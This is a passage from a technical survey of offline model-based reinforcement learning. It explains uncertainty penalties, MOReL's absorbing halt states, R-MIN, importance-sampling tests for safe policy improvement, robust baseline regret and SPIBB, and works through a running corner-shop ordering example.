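Schneegass, Hans and Udluft's DUIPI applies the deduction later in the calculation. (The name stands for Diagonal Approximation of Uncertainty Incorporating Policy Iteration.) An action value, Q(s, a), is the expected discounted total from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. DUIPI estimates the variance of Q from the uncertainty in the learned rewards and transition probabilities, working backwards through the same equations that produce Q. It then ranks actions by

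Q_u(s, a) = Q(s, a) − ξ · √Var(Q(s, a))

RaMDP adds up penalties as if every error along a path made the estimated return too high, whereas DUIPI adds variances, which allows for errors that partly cancel.

If Q is normally distributed and the variance is right, ξ = 2.33 gives a lower bound that holds with 99% probability. But the variance is only approximate, because DUIPI treats the equations as linear and ignores correlations between pairs. Scholl and colleagues tested ξ = 2.33 on a simulated boat that has to stay near a waterfall without going over. The bound held in every run, but the policy was hardly better than the baseline with 100,000 recorded steps, and clearly better only with 500,000. When they tuned ξ for performance instead, they chose 0.1 on one benchmark and 0.5 on the other, which would give confidence levels of only 54% and 69% if Q were normally distributed and the variance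 were right.

Scholl and colleagues also found that DUIPI could choose actions that never occurred in the data. The method starts from a prior distribution over transition probabilities, so even a state-action pair with no observations gets an estimated value and a finite variance. If the estimate is high enough, it outweighs the deduction for uncertainty. They added a rule that sets the probability of a never-observed action to zero wherever possible. The rule is no longer a penalty, because it applies however high the action's predicted reward is. It improved performance so strongly and consistently that they reported results only for the modified version.

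### How researchers set penalties now

The basic method has changed little since 2020. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook-style survey, still gives the penalized reward as r − λu, where u is usually the disagreement between several models. *MOBODY* (2025), which combines data from two systems with different dynamics, uses the disagreement among seven models and weights the penalty by β.

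Researchers still commonly choose the weight by trial and error. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work on Real Robots* (2025) compared several values of the weight λ for a four-legged robot. At 0.5 and below, the policy earned high rewards in the model by exploiting the model's errors, while at 1.0 it improved steadily and stayed where the model was reliable. Too large a penalty can be just as damaging. *Lifted Bellman Linear Programming for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) varied penalties that do not measure model error, and found that only one of four settings worked on all three of its tasks. On a puzzle task, the success rate was 60% at a weight of 1, 93% at 2.5 and zero at 10.

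Some methods adjust the penalty automatically. Lu and colleagues let the penalty's weight, λ, change during training to meet a fixed target, which was the same for every set of recordings. This gave an average score of 49, compared with 34 for MOPO with separately tuned weights and 65 for their own full search on each set. Somebody still has to choose the target, and it is not tied to the largest error the model could make.

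Other work tries to improve u itself. *UNIQ* (2026) applies conformal calibration to estimated values instead of a learned model. Conformal calibration sets an error threshold from held-out data, and *UNIQ* recomputes this threshold as training proceeds. The method's penalty weight, κ, still varies by task, but it is chosen from held-out data, without trials in the real system. Like a PAC guarantee, the usual conformal guarantee covers only new cases from the same distribution as the held-out ones. *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) argues that inaccurate penalties at individual pairs harm performance, and instead keeps a probability distribution over whole models while it optimises the policy.

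*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) argues for dropping the explicit penalty, which it interprets as a softened form of planning against the worst plausible model. Benchmark scores may not settle whether the penalty is needed. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained pessimistic planners on rewards that were all zero, random or the negative of the true ones. The resulting policies often beat the policy that had collected the data. They argue that this happens because strong enough pessimism keeps a policy close to the data, which in many benchmarks is already good behaviour. Their proof covers MOPO, among other methods. A penalty can therefore score well on such data even if u is a poor measure of the model's error.

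*Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) restores the proof's premise with two penalties. For state-action pairs that the data cover, it subtracts βu(s, a), on the assumption that this is at least as large as the error there. For all other pairs, it subtracts V_max, an upper bound on the error in value, and ends the imagined run, much as a halt state would. The estimate u then has to be reliable only for covered pairs, but the method needs a detector that identifies those pairs correctly.

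## Absorbing halt states in the planner's model

A penalty lowers the score of a plan that passes through an unknown state-action pair, but the planner still counts the rewards the model predicts afterwards. MOReL discards those predictions and sends the plan to a halt state.

### Building the pessimistic MDP

Kidambi and colleagues set out the method in four steps:

1. Fit a model P̂ of the next state to the recorded data. The reward function r is assumed known, although a program could learn it as well.
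2. Build a detector that labels each pair known or unknown, where α is the largest model error allowed at a known pair.
3. Add the state HALT. After a known pair, the next state follows P̂. After an unknown pair, and in HALT itself, the next state is always HALT. The reward is −κ in HALT and r(s, a) everywhere else.
4. Search this pessimistic MDP for the best policy, using any ordinary planning algorithm.

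Under this definition an unknown pair still earns its own reward, and the charge starts one step later. (Elsewhere in the paper, −κ is loosely described as the reward for the unknown pairs themselves.)

Suppose the corner shop never makes or loses more than £250 a day, κ = £250 and γ = 0.95. The routine order, at £100 a day, is worth £2,000. Ordering ten crates when four are left earns the predicted £250 once and then loses £250 a day for ever, so it is worth −£4,500. The street party no longer affects the plan, and nobody had to work out how large the penalty needed to be.

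HALT exists only in the model, so the real shop would carry on trading after an unknown order.

### The two halves of the guarantee

Let J(π) be a policy's true value and J_p(π) its value in the pessimistic MDP with κ = R_max. The main theorem of Kidambi and colleagues has two halves, which hold for every policy π:

J_p(π) ≤ J(π) + A + B

J_p(π) ≥ J(π) − A − B − C(π)

The three terms are

A = (2R_max / (1 − γ)) · D₀

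B = (2γR_max / (1 − γ)²) · α

C(π) = (2R_max / (1 − γ)) · E[γ^T]

A accounts for error in the estimated distribution of the first state, and D₀ is the total variation distance between that estimate and the true distribution. B accounts for the model's remaining errors at known pairs. C accounts for the loss from halting and depends on the hitting time T, the number of steps before π first reaches an unknown pair in the real system. If π never reaches one, T is infinite and C is zero.

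The first half protects against model exploitation because a policy's score in the pessimistic MDP can exceed its true value by at most A + B, however much P̂ overestimates the value of the unknown pairs. The second half limits how far the halt state can lower a good policy's score below its true value.

The proof uses an intermediate MDP that has the true dynamics at known pairs and HALT after unknown ones. When the same policy runs in this MDP and in the pessimistic MDP, the two runs can stay identical at each step with probability at least 1 − α, so the chance that they have diverged after t steps is at most αt. Once they diverge, their rewards differ by at most 2R_max per step, and the discounted sum of the expected differences gives B.

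The intermediate MDP and the real system are identical until the first unknown pair. After that, the real system's reward at each step is at least HALT's, so halting never raises a policy's value. The real reward is also at most R_max per step, so halting lowers the value by at most 2R_max/(1 − γ), discounted by γ^T.

This argument depends on setting κ = R_max, which makes HALT worth −R_max/(1 − γ), the lowest value possible from any state. With κ = 0, HALT would be worth zero. If γ = 0.99 and every known action has a reward of −0.5, staying among known pairs is worth −50, so a planner would improve its predicted score by heading for an unknown pair.

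With γ = 0.99 and R_max = 1, all values lie between −100 and 100, so the values of two policies can differ by at most 200. A policy that first takes an unknown pair at step 20 may lose up to 164 in the pessimistic MDP, while one that first does so at step 200 loses at most 27. A model error of α = 0.001 adds 19.8, and when α is above about 0.01, the allowance B exceeds 200 and the bound is useless. Such small errors are hard to certify even for the shop, where the count-based bound of Petrik and colleagues requires about 7.3 million observations of a pair to guarantee α = 0.001.

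A corollary compares the chosen policy π̂ with the optimal policy π*. If π̂ is within ε_π of the best score in the pessimistic MDP, then

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ ε_π + 2A + 2B + C(π*)

A and B double because the model may both overestimate π̂'s value and underestimate π*'s. C appears only for π*, because halting cannot make the model overestimate π̂'s value. The same proof works with any other policy in place of π*, including the baseline.

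At known pairs, this does not improve on a penalty. For the shop with α = 0.1, 2B is 152 · R_max, the same allowance that the count-based penalty needed.

### A limit on every method

Kidambi and colleagues also prove that missing data must sometimes reduce the reward a planner earns, whatever method it uses. Their example is a chain of states with a reward only at the far end. The data include the action that leads from the first state to the second, but not the actions that lead further. Any labelling of the untried actions fits the data equally well, so a learned policy has to guess which action leads onward, and by the time it reaches the end, the discounted reward is close to nothing.

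Let ε be the share of its discounted time that the optimal policy spends on pairs missing from the data. For small ε, the proposition states that some problem exists where every learned policy falls short of the optimal one by at least

(R_max / 4(1 − γ)²) · ε / ln(1/(1 − γ))

With unlimited data and perfect planning, MOReL's shortfall is at most 2R_max · ε/(1 − γ)². The worst-case lower bound is smaller by a factor of 8 ln(1/(1 − γ)), which is about 37 at γ = 0.99. The published proof of the lower bound seems to be off by a constant factor, because the optimal policy in its example can spend nearly 10ε of its time on missing pairs. Correcting this widens the gap between the bounds but doesn't change how the loss grows with the horizon. In the worst case, then, no treatment of unknown pairs can remove the dependence on what the data cover.

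### Halting as the largest penalty

Halting is equivalent to a penalty whose size depends on what the model predicts. Let V̂ be the predicted value of the state that follows an unknown pair. Replacing that state with HALT subtracts

γ · (V̂ + R_max / (1 − γ))

from the pair's value. At γ = 0.99 and R_max = 1, this is 198 if the model predicts the best possible future and nothing if it predicts the worst. The penalty in the theorem of Yu and colleagues also reaches 198 when the error estimate takes its maximum of 2. So a large enough penalty deters the planner at least as strongly as halting does.

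Unlike a maximal penalty, halting penalizes a policy only once. If a rival policy enters an unknown region at step 200 and stays there, a maximal penalty subtracts 198 at every step from then on. The penalty theorem then allows the chosen policy to fall short of this rival by about 5,300, in a problem where values span 200. The halting theorem allows a shortfall of 27, plus the terms for errors at known pairs. Halting therefore gives a sharper guarantee of the same kind.

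Halting also has a cost: unlike a penalty, it gives a plan no credit for crossing one doubtful pair and returning to familiar states.

The planner can still choose a plan that reaches an unknown pair, because rewards earned before that pair, though not after it, can outweigh the loss from halting. A plan that earns 1 a step for 200 steps and then enters HALT scores 73, while a plan that earns 0.5 a step forever among known pairs scores 50. The planner picks the first, which is correct if only expected return matters, but someone who needs the system never to enter unknown territory would want the second.

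R-MIN, which Scholl and colleagues made by inverting R-max, applies the same idea to a table of counts. A state-action pair that appears at most N∧ times in the data is treated as unknown and gets the value R_min/(1 − γ), where R_min is the lowest reward. The program applies this rule in every round of its value calculation, so the low value also spreads to pairs that are likely to lead to an unknown one. Unlike MOReL, R-MIN ignores the unknown pair's own reward.

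Scholl and colleagues chose N∧ = 3 on both of their benchmarks because it performed best. On the benchmark with 50 states and four actions, the bound of Petrik and colleagues takes 22 observations to fall below the largest possible error at δ = 0.05, whereas R-MIN treats a state-action pair as known after four. Its test for unknown pairs is therefore a rule of thumb, although the value it assigns to them is a true worst case.

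A program that ends an imagined run can still go wrong if it relies on a guess about what would have come next. Many methods imagine only short runs and use an estimated value for the state where each run stops. Some states appear only at the end of a run, so the program uses their estimated values without ever correcting them. *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) showed this in a simple problem where a point moves around a plane. The program had the true dynamics, but its runs lasted 10 steps instead of the full 30. Its value estimates exploded and it failed to learn. Correcting only the estimates at those end states fixed the problem. HALT avoids this failure because its value is fixed in advance.

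### When every plan reaches an unknown pair

Suppose nine crates are left one evening, and the shop's ledger has no record of an evening with nine. All 11 possible orders are unknown. In the pessimistic MDP each leads to HALT, so the planner ranks them by the next day's profit alone and ignores the stock they leave behind. In R-MIN all 11 have the same value, and the choice depends on how the program breaks ties. A penalty could give them different values if the model generalises from evenings with eight crates and the error estimate is smaller for some orders than for others.

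If the unknown pairs lie further ahead, the planner delays reaching them. With γ = 0.99, R_max = 1 and no rewards on the way, a plan that takes an unknown pair at step 5 scores about −94, and one that does so at step 50 scores about −60. The detector gives both pairs the same label, so the planner picks the later one even if the first is an ordinary road that nobody recorded and the second is the edge of a cliff.

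The theorem still holds in such cases, but it guarantees very little about the chosen policy. MOReL returns that policy anyway. Refusing to deploy it would require an additional rule, such as a minimum score.

### A detector that certifies and one that guesses

If the detector labels an accurate pair unknown, the planner may miss a good plan, but its score remains a valid lower bound, up to A + B. The bound fails if the detector labels an inaccurate pair known.

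The program that Kidambi and colleagues tested has no certificate for the pairs it labels known. It trains four neural networks on the same data, with different initial weights and a different order of examples. It labels a pair unknown if the largest distance between any two networks' predictions exceeds a threshold. The threshold is the average disagreement on the recorded data plus a multiple of its standard deviation, and it has no established connection to α. The researchers also set the program's tuning constants by running policies in the real environment, which was a simulator for these tasks but would be unavailable to a hospital or factory with only recorded data.

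The program's version of halting is also milder. It ends the imagined run with a single penalty and adds none for later steps. For the hopping robot, the halt reward was 50 below the lowest recorded reward, while a good run earned about 3,600. Most of the deterrent must therefore have come from losing the rest of the run. In a separate test, the researchers set the penalty to zero and found that its size mattered little as long as it was not a bonus. They point out that rewards in these tasks are mostly positive and indicate progress. In a task with only negative rewards, halting without a penalty could give a higher total reward than continuing.

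The same test varied the threshold for the hopping robot. The figures are averages over the last 100 of 1,000 training rounds.

| Threshold, as a multiple of the largest disagreement in the data | Value in the pessimistic MDP | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,315 | 2,082 |
| 0.2 | 2,480 | 3,244 |
| 0.5 | 3,075 | 3,360 |
| 1 | 3,543 | 3,596 |
| 5 | 3,246 | 3,028 |
| No halt state | 3,656 | 2,810 |

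Up to a multiple of 1, the model's score was below the true value, as expected from the theory. At a multiple of 5 it was 218 too high, and without a halt state it was 846 too high. On this single task, the strictest threshold gave the worst policy of all, worse than having no halt state. Kidambi and colleagues attribute this to the abrupt endings, which make the search slow and noisy.

### How networks can agree and be wrong

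Four networks trained on the same records can make the same mistakes, particularly if they have the same structure. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* includes a simple example in which the next state jumps as the action crosses a boundary. Standard networks smoothed over the jump and predicted a state in between, which never occurs. Several such networks would all tend to make this error, so their agreement would be poor evidence that the prediction is right.

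*COMBO* (2021) compared an ensemble's uncertainty with its true error on two tasks that require a robot to do something new. In one a cheetah has to jump, and in the other a four-legged robot has to run at an angle. The largest variance predicted by any network, which is the measure MOPO uses, predicted the error poorly on both tasks. MOReL's detector measures disagreement between the networks instead, so this result is only indirect evidence about it.

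*UNIQ* views disagreement more favourably, as a reliable sign of uncertainty in regions without training data, but one whose scale depends on the task. Singh's detailed test in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) of the five-member ensemble used for the four-legged robot's reward penalty in the previous section fits this description. Over 100-step forecasts, the rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.90, so disagreement identified the ensemble's worse predictions very well. But only 4.6% of the errors were within one standard deviation of the ensemble's spread, compared with 68% for a well-calibrated normal distribution.

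Part of the shortfall arises because that program gives every ensemble member the average prediction as its next input, so the members cannot drift apart as their errors accumulate. When Singh let each member continue from its own predictions, coverage rose to 33%. The members also share most of their network, which limits how their predictions can differ. MOReL uses four separate networks and compares their predictions one step at a time, so its detector may do better. Singh used data from one robot with one gait and trained no policy, so the effect on planning is unknown.

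Errors of scale matter less for halting than for a penalty. A penalty has to be about as large as the possible loss at each pair, but a detector only has to put the bad pairs above its threshold and the good ones below it. Scale still matters for certifying α, which requires knowing how much error a given disagreement represents.

Even if a good ranking lets a detector catch 99% of the badly overrated pairs, the planner may still build its plan around the rest. Measurements by Lu and colleagues also suggest that planning can weaken a detector. For the cheetah robot, the correlation between penalty and error was clearly lower on runs that exploited the model.

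### The experiments of 2020

Kidambi and colleagues tested MOReL on four simulated robots, using five datasets of a million steps each for every robot. The data came from a partly trained policy with varying amounts of random behaviour mixed in. MOReL had the best average result in 12 of the 20 settings, and the next best method led in 5. MOReL led in all ten settings for the hopper and the four-legged robot, but in none of the five for the cheetah.

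The researchers also ran the same planner without a halt state. At first it performed about as well as some established methods that learn without a model. After a few hundred updates, its real performance fell on three of the four robots, while MOReL's kept rising almost steadily.

Halting could not make up for poor data. The four-legged robot scored 1,001 when the recordings came from an untrained, random policy, compared with 3,663 when they came from the partly trained one.

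On D4RL, the standard set of offline benchmarks, MOReL averaged 64.4 over 12 datasets and MOPO averaged 36.6. MOReL was ahead on all eight hopper and walker sets and behind on all four cheetah sets. Halting can't be credited with the whole gap, because the two programs also differed in their networks, planning algorithms and tuning. The largest gap was on the hopper data that were half expert, where MOReL scored 109. Lu and colleagues later came close to both that score and MOReL's average by using tuned penalties.

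In February 2026, *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* reported average scores of 70.3 for MOPO and 80.0 for MOBILE, a newer penalty method, but did not include MOReL. MOPO's score has nearly doubled since 2020, probably because of better implementations and perhaps a later release of the recordings, so MOReL's older 64.4 is not comparable with these scores.

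### Why ending runs works so well on benchmarks

*Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* raises doubts about benchmark scores that apply to MOReL too. Li and colleagues prove that sufficiently pessimistic planners, including MOReL, approximately solve the problem of maximising the reward in the data while staying within the situations that the data cover. The proof assumes that the data cover everything the optimal policy does, which excludes the case where every plan reaches an unknown pair.

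The "survival instinct" of the title is this tendency to stay, over the long run, in states that the data covers. One of the paper's examples is a grid with a key to reach and lava to avoid. Recordings stop early if the agent touches the lava and otherwise continue to the end of the episode. The planner assigns the lowest return to recordings that stop early, so it learns to go to the key and stay there, even when the rewards in the data are wrong. A program that only imitates the recorded actions fails, because an action can be common in the data and still lead to a place where the recordings stop.

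Something similar may help MOReL with the hopping robot, whose runs end when it falls. A planner that tries to keep its imagined run going has to keep the robot upright, whether or not the detector measures model error well. The effect depends on recordings stopping because the robot failed. If they stopped whenever the robot completed its task, and the program treated whatever came next as unknown, the same planner could learn never to finish. Li and colleagues warn that even the correct reward may not produce the right behaviour if the data is biased in the wrong direction.

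### Truncation without relying on agreement

MC-ETM, the method in *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, uses a learned energy function E(s, a, s′) as its detector instead of disagreement. The energy should be low if s′ is a plausible next state and high otherwise. Training contrasts each recorded next state with 20 false ones, made by compressing the recorded state to a few numbers, altering them slightly and expanding the result. The false states are therefore close to real ones and hard to distinguish from them.

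To make a prediction, the program starts from a guess and adjusts it step by step towards lower energy. If the final energy is still above a threshold δ, the program has found no plausible next state and ends the imagined run. Otherwise, it subtracts a penalty based on how much five such models disagree about the value of what follows.

In a test on one cheetah dataset, the correlation between energy and prediction error was 0.79. The unfamiliar examples were ordinary data with added noise, which may be easier to recognise than pairs a planner picks because the model overrates them. The threshold also needed tuning for each dataset, and the chosen values ranged from −10 to 5.

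The theory allows for a loss when a rival policy leaves the low-energy region, but unlike MOReL's bound, it considers only the probability of leaving, not how late the policy leaves. At γ = 0.99 and R_max = 1, a rival that always leaves at step 200 adds 200 to the allowed shortfall, compared with 27 in MOReL's theorem. The program gives the end of a run a value of 0 instead of the worst possible value. This is pessimistic only if true values are never negative, although the program does keep its own value targets from falling below 0.

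MC-ETM averaged 80.8 on D4RL, which is too close to MOBILE's 80.0 to establish that it is better. The ablation tests, in which the researchers removed one part at a time, are more informative about halting. For the hopping robot, the score fell from 107 to 94 without truncation and to 69 without the penalty. For the walker and the cheetah too, removing truncation lowered the score slightly and removing the penalty lowered it much more. The paper attributes this to some unreliable pairs getting past the energy test, where the policy exploits the model's errors if there is no penalty.

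## Testing a new policy and keeping the old one if it fails

A planner with a penalty or a halt state always returns some policy, even when the best score it can find is very low. A deployment test helps the owner decide whether to use that policy. If the new policy fails, the owner keeps the existing one and loses only a possible improvement.

### What ζ and δ allow

Let π_b be the baseline and π̂ the policy that a method returns. In symbols, safe policy improvement (SPI) requires

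Pr[ J(π̂) ≥ J(π_b) − ζ ] ≥ 1 − δ

*Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that, because of the margin ζ, a policy can meet the definition without improving on the baseline. The margin applies to the discounted total, so with γ = 0.95, a ζ of £100 permits the corner shop to lose £5 a day for ever. If the owner replaces the policy ten times, and each new policy becomes the next baseline, the permitted losses add up to £1,000, half the discounted total of the £100-a-day routine.

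δ is the allowed probability of a loss larger than ζ, and it puts no limit on how large that loss may be. Nor does it give the chance that a policy which has passed is bad. Suppose 1,000 shops each test a new policy with ζ = 0 and δ = 0.05, and 980 of these policies are worse than the baseline. Up to 49 of the bad ones can be expected to pass. If 10 of the 20 good ones also pass, 49 of the 59 adopted policies are bad, though every shop's test keeps its promise. Haroon and Fleming (2026), in *Certified Safety Curation*, acknowledge the same limit for their certificate, which bounds the share of unsafe recordings in a training set. Where certificates are rare, the chance that a certified set breaks the bound can exceed δ.

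A test that always returns the baseline satisfies the definition with ζ = 0 and δ = 0, so a test must also accept good policies to be useful.

### High-confidence policy improvement

*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) gives a procedure for such a test. The user chooses δ and a floor, the lowest acceptable value. To protect a baseline, the user would set the floor to J(π_b) or J(π_b) − ζ. The data are trajectories, each a complete record of one run.

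1. Put a fifth of the trajectories in a training set and the rest in a test set.
2. Use the training set to find one candidate policy. Any learning method will do, but Thomas and colleagues look for the policy with the highest predicted value among those they expect to pass.
3. Use the test set to compute a lower bound that exceeds the candidate's true value with probability at most δ.
4. If the bound reaches the floor, return the candidate. Otherwise return "No Solution Found", and the user keeps the baseline.

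Splitting the data guards against a form of the optimizer's curse. If someone tests two bad policies on the same data, the chance that at least one passes can be as high as 2δ, and a search may consider thousands of policies. Testing a single candidate, on data not used to choose it, keeps the chance of passing a bad policy at or below δ.

In their experiments, Thomas and colleagues set the floor to an estimate of the initial policy's value. If such an estimate is too low, a new policy can meet the floor and still be worse than the initial policy.

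### Importance weights over ten steps

The lower bound concerns a policy that nobody has run. Thomas and colleagues obtain it by importance sampling, which gives more weight to recorded trajectories that the candidate would produce more often than the baseline. A trajectory's weight is the product, over all its steps, of

π(a | s) / π_b(a | s)

The average of weight times return is an unbiased estimate of the candidate's value.

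Suppose the shop's baseline tosses a coin each evening to choose between four crates and five, and the candidate orders five with probability 0.8. Each order of five contributes a ratio of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, and each order of four contributes 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. Over ten evenings, a trajectory in which every order is five crates has a weight of 1.6¹⁰, or about 110, while one with five orders of each size has a weight of about 0.11. The first kind occurs once in 1,024 trajectories on average, but it counts as much as 1,024 of the second kind. An unusual event during that one trajectory, such as a street party, could therefore distort the whole estimate.

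The method needs no model because the transition probabilities change a trajectory's likelihood by the same factor under both policies. They cancel in the ratio, leaving only the action probabilities. A candidate policy that exploits errors in a learned model therefore gains nothing from them in this test. Unlike a penalty, the test does not depend on an error estimate. It also works when states are continuous or only partly recorded.

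The test still assumes that the process stays the same, that the user knows the baseline's action probabilities, and that the baseline has tried the actions the candidate takes. If the owner has always ordered five crates, every trajectory has weight zero for a candidate that always orders four. Thomas and colleagues scale returns from 0 to 1, so the estimate is 0, the lowest possible value, and the candidate fails.

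They turn the average into a lower bound by capping each weighted return at a constant and subtracting a margin that depends on the cap and the observed variance. Capping can only lower the average, so the bound stays valid. This method comes from their companion paper, *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (2015). They also tried a t-test and a bootstrap, which resamples the data. Both usually need fewer trajectories but limit the error rate to δ only approximately.

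On a simulated task in which an underpowered car has to get up a hill, the strict bound allowed an improvement with 900 trajectories. Restricting the search to mixtures of the initial policy and a new one reduced the number to 400. In repeated runs on this task, bad policies passed less than 0.6% of the time with any of the three bounds, while the allowed rate was 5%.

### The cost of long tasks

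If the candidate always orders five, only runs of ten fives get a nonzero weight, which is 2¹⁰ = 1,024 for each. Even if every run has a return of 0.8, the strict bound needs roughly 600,000 trajectories to establish, at δ = 0.05, that the candidate's value is at least 0.7. That is more than 16,000 years of evenings, and each evening added to the run roughly doubles the number of trajectories needed.

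In *Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2017), Guo, Thomas and Brunskill proved that the mean squared error can grow as fast as 2^H, where H is the number of steps, even if each reward is weighted only by the ratios up to the step where it is received. But a step contributes to this growth only if the policies differ there, since otherwise its ratio is 1. If the new policy changes only one three-step routine that occurs once in a long task, the worst-case growth depends on those three steps alone.

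*Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (2018) proposes another way to avoid the long product, which is to weight each state-action pair by the ratio of how often the new policy visits it to how often the old one does. These ratios depend on the unknown transition probabilities, so a program has to estimate them, and errors in the estimates can bias the result. *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (Liu, Bacon and Brunskill, 2019) showed that neither this weighting nor the step-by-step kind is certain to reduce variance over a finite horizon, even though both avoid the full product.

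Wang (2026), in *The Certification Exponent*, asked how much of the data any valid test would need. Imagine all the environments in which the new policy is no better than the baseline, and take the one whose records would look most like the real ones. Let K* be the difference between the two distributions of records, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. A test that errs with probability at most δ needs, on average, at least

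ln(1/δ) / K*

trajectories. In one of Wang's examples K* is 0.021, which gives 143 trajectories at δ = 0.05 and 329 at δ = 0.001. Extra confidence is therefore fairly cheap. Poor coverage costs much more, because it can make K* tiny.

Wang's own test is a betting game. It starts with £1 and bets on each trajectory at odds that are fair or worse if the new policy is no improvement. It certifies the policy once the £1 has grown to £1/δ, which is £20 at δ = 0.05. If the policy is no improvement, the chance of ever reaching that amount is at most δ. On tasks that require memory, the median number of trajectories was 1.13 to 1.43 times the theoretical minimum. Older kinds of bound, including the 2015 kind, needed 9 to 52 times more data or failed altogether. Much of the data the older tests needed was therefore due to loose bounds, but no choice of estimator can reduce the requirement below Wang's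 minimum. Making assumptions about the environment can reduce it further, but errors become more frequent if those assumptions are false.

Some improvements are impossible to certify with any amount of data. A new policy that takes actions the baseline never takes can pass only if it would still beat the baseline when each of those actions earns the worst possible reward. Wang generated 40 random problems of this kind. Certification was impossible in 26, and the new policy was better in 18 of those.

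### Small steps and repeated tests

Weights stay small if the new policy stays close to the old one. In *Learning Multi-Agent Orchestration*, Liu and Xiong (2026) use this to train a program that decides which of several language-model workers to call next. Their basic update raises or lowers each action's probability by at most 25%, 50% or 100% of its current value, so over five decisions no weight can exceed about 3, 8 or 32, respectively.

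After fixing the candidates, Liu and Xiong collect new trajectories with the current policy and compute a lower bound on each candidate's improvement. They adopt the candidate with the highest bound if that bound is positive, and otherwise keep the current policy. In 6,000 trials on small problems where they could calculate the true gain, the test never accepted a harmful candidate. The bound applies to reward minus a penalty for computation, on problems like those in the test data, so an accepted update can still lower accuracy.

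Small steps tend to bring small gains, which is a reason to repeat the procedure. Over k tests, the chance of accepting at least one bad policy can be as high as kδ. The 2015 paper gave this bound as 2δ, which Thomas (2017) corrected in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015*. At δ = 0.05, the corrected bound reaches 1 after 20 tests and no longer limits the risk. Liu and Xiong instead allow an error probability of δ/2 in the first round, δ/4 in the next, and so on. The total never exceeds δ, but later rounds require stronger evidence.

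### Comparing both policies in the same model

Importance sampling ignores whatever the learned model gets right. Petrik and colleagues keep the model, together with their count-based bound e(s, a) on its error. Let Ξ be the set of all transition models ξ that differ from the learned one by at most e(s, a) at every pair. They look for the policy with the largest worst-case improvement:

max over π of min over ξ in Ξ of [ J(π, ξ) − J(π_b, ξ) ]

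They call this minimising robust baseline regret. The baseline scores zero against itself, so the maximum is never negative. If Ξ contains the true model, as it does with probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen policy is at least as good as the baseline (ζ = 0). If no policy can guarantee a gain, the baseline is a solution.

A more cautious test requires the new policy's lowest value over Ξ to exceed the baseline's highest, as in the earlier example where −9 had to exceed +10. Because these two values can come from different models, a baseline of uncertain value would fail this test even when compared with itself.

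Comparing both policies in the same model also gives a reason to randomise. Suppose action A beats the baseline by 1 in one possible model and matches it in another, while action B does the reverse. Neither action guarantees a gain, but choosing between them with a fair coin gives an expected gain of ½ in either model.

Finding the exact solution is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every problem efficiently. Even finding the worst model for a given policy is NP-hard. When the policies are evaluated separately, an adversary can choose the worst transitions state by state. In a joint comparison, a transition that hurts the new policy may also hurt the baseline, so the adversary's best choice in one state depends on its choices in others. Petrik and colleagues prove the result by encoding logic puzzles in these choices.

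Their practical algorithm assumes that the model is exactly right about the baseline's own actions. This fixes the baseline's value and leaves a standard problem that computers can solve efficiently. The assumption is reasonable if the baseline always takes the same action in each state and has produced plenty of data. Laroche and colleagues object that the approximation has no formal proof, and that if the baseline has some chance of taking every action, the assumption removes all the uncertainty and leaves planning without safeguards. Importance sampling, by contrast, can't evaluate actions that the baseline never takes.

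### One doubtful region can block the whole policy

Suppose a new ordering policy earns £5 a day more than the baseline, or £100 over the planning horizon, through changes that the ledger supports well. It also places an untried order on the 2% of evenings when nine crates are left. The old order earns £100 on each of those evenings, and the new one could lose £250. The worst case is then £350 lower on each such evening, or £140 lower over the horizon, even if later days are unaffected. Since this exceeds the £100 gain, a test of the whole policy rejects it, and the shop loses the well-supported changes along with the untried order.

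Petrik and colleagues criticise earlier methods for this all-or-nothing choice. Maximising the worst-case improvement avoids it, because the search can keep the old order on the doubtful evenings and change the rest. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) gets a similar result for choices between two actions. Its learner may abstain in some cases, and the program uses the baseline's action in those cases before testing the combined policy on separate data. Laroche and colleagues copy the baseline's probabilities for each state-action pair that has little data.

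## Copying the baseline where data are scarce

The shop's new ordering policy was rejected because of one untried order on nine-crate evenings, even though the data supported its changes on all other evenings. Safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB), developed by Laroche and colleagues, avoids this by treating each state-action pair separately. It copies the baseline's action probabilities where data are scarce and optimises everywhere else.

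### One step of the algorithm

The user picks a count threshold, N∧. All pairs that occur fewer than N∧ times in the data form the bootstrapped set, B. The program starts with the baseline as its current policy and then repeats two operations:

1. Evaluate the current policy in the learned model, which gives an estimated value Q(s, a) for every pair.
2. In each state, give every action in B its baseline probability. Add up the baseline's probabilities for the other actions, and give the whole sum to whichever of them has the highest Q.

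It stops when the policy no longer changes. Laroche and colleagues prove that the final policy has the highest predicted value of all policies that copy the baseline on B.

The paper's appendix gives an example with one state and four actions, where actions 1 and 4 are in B. The last column shows what a planner without safeguards would do.

| Action | Estimated value | Data | Baseline | SPIBB | No safeguards |
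|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Scarce | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | Ample | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | Ample | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | Scarce | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 |

SPIBB gives action 3 the combined baseline probability of actions 2 and 3, which is 0.7. This raises the state's predicted value from 2.6 to 3.0. The planner without safeguards predicts 4.0, but that prediction rests on only a handful of observations of action 4. SPIBB keeps actions 1 and 4 at their baseline probabilities, even though action 4 looks best and action 1 worst.

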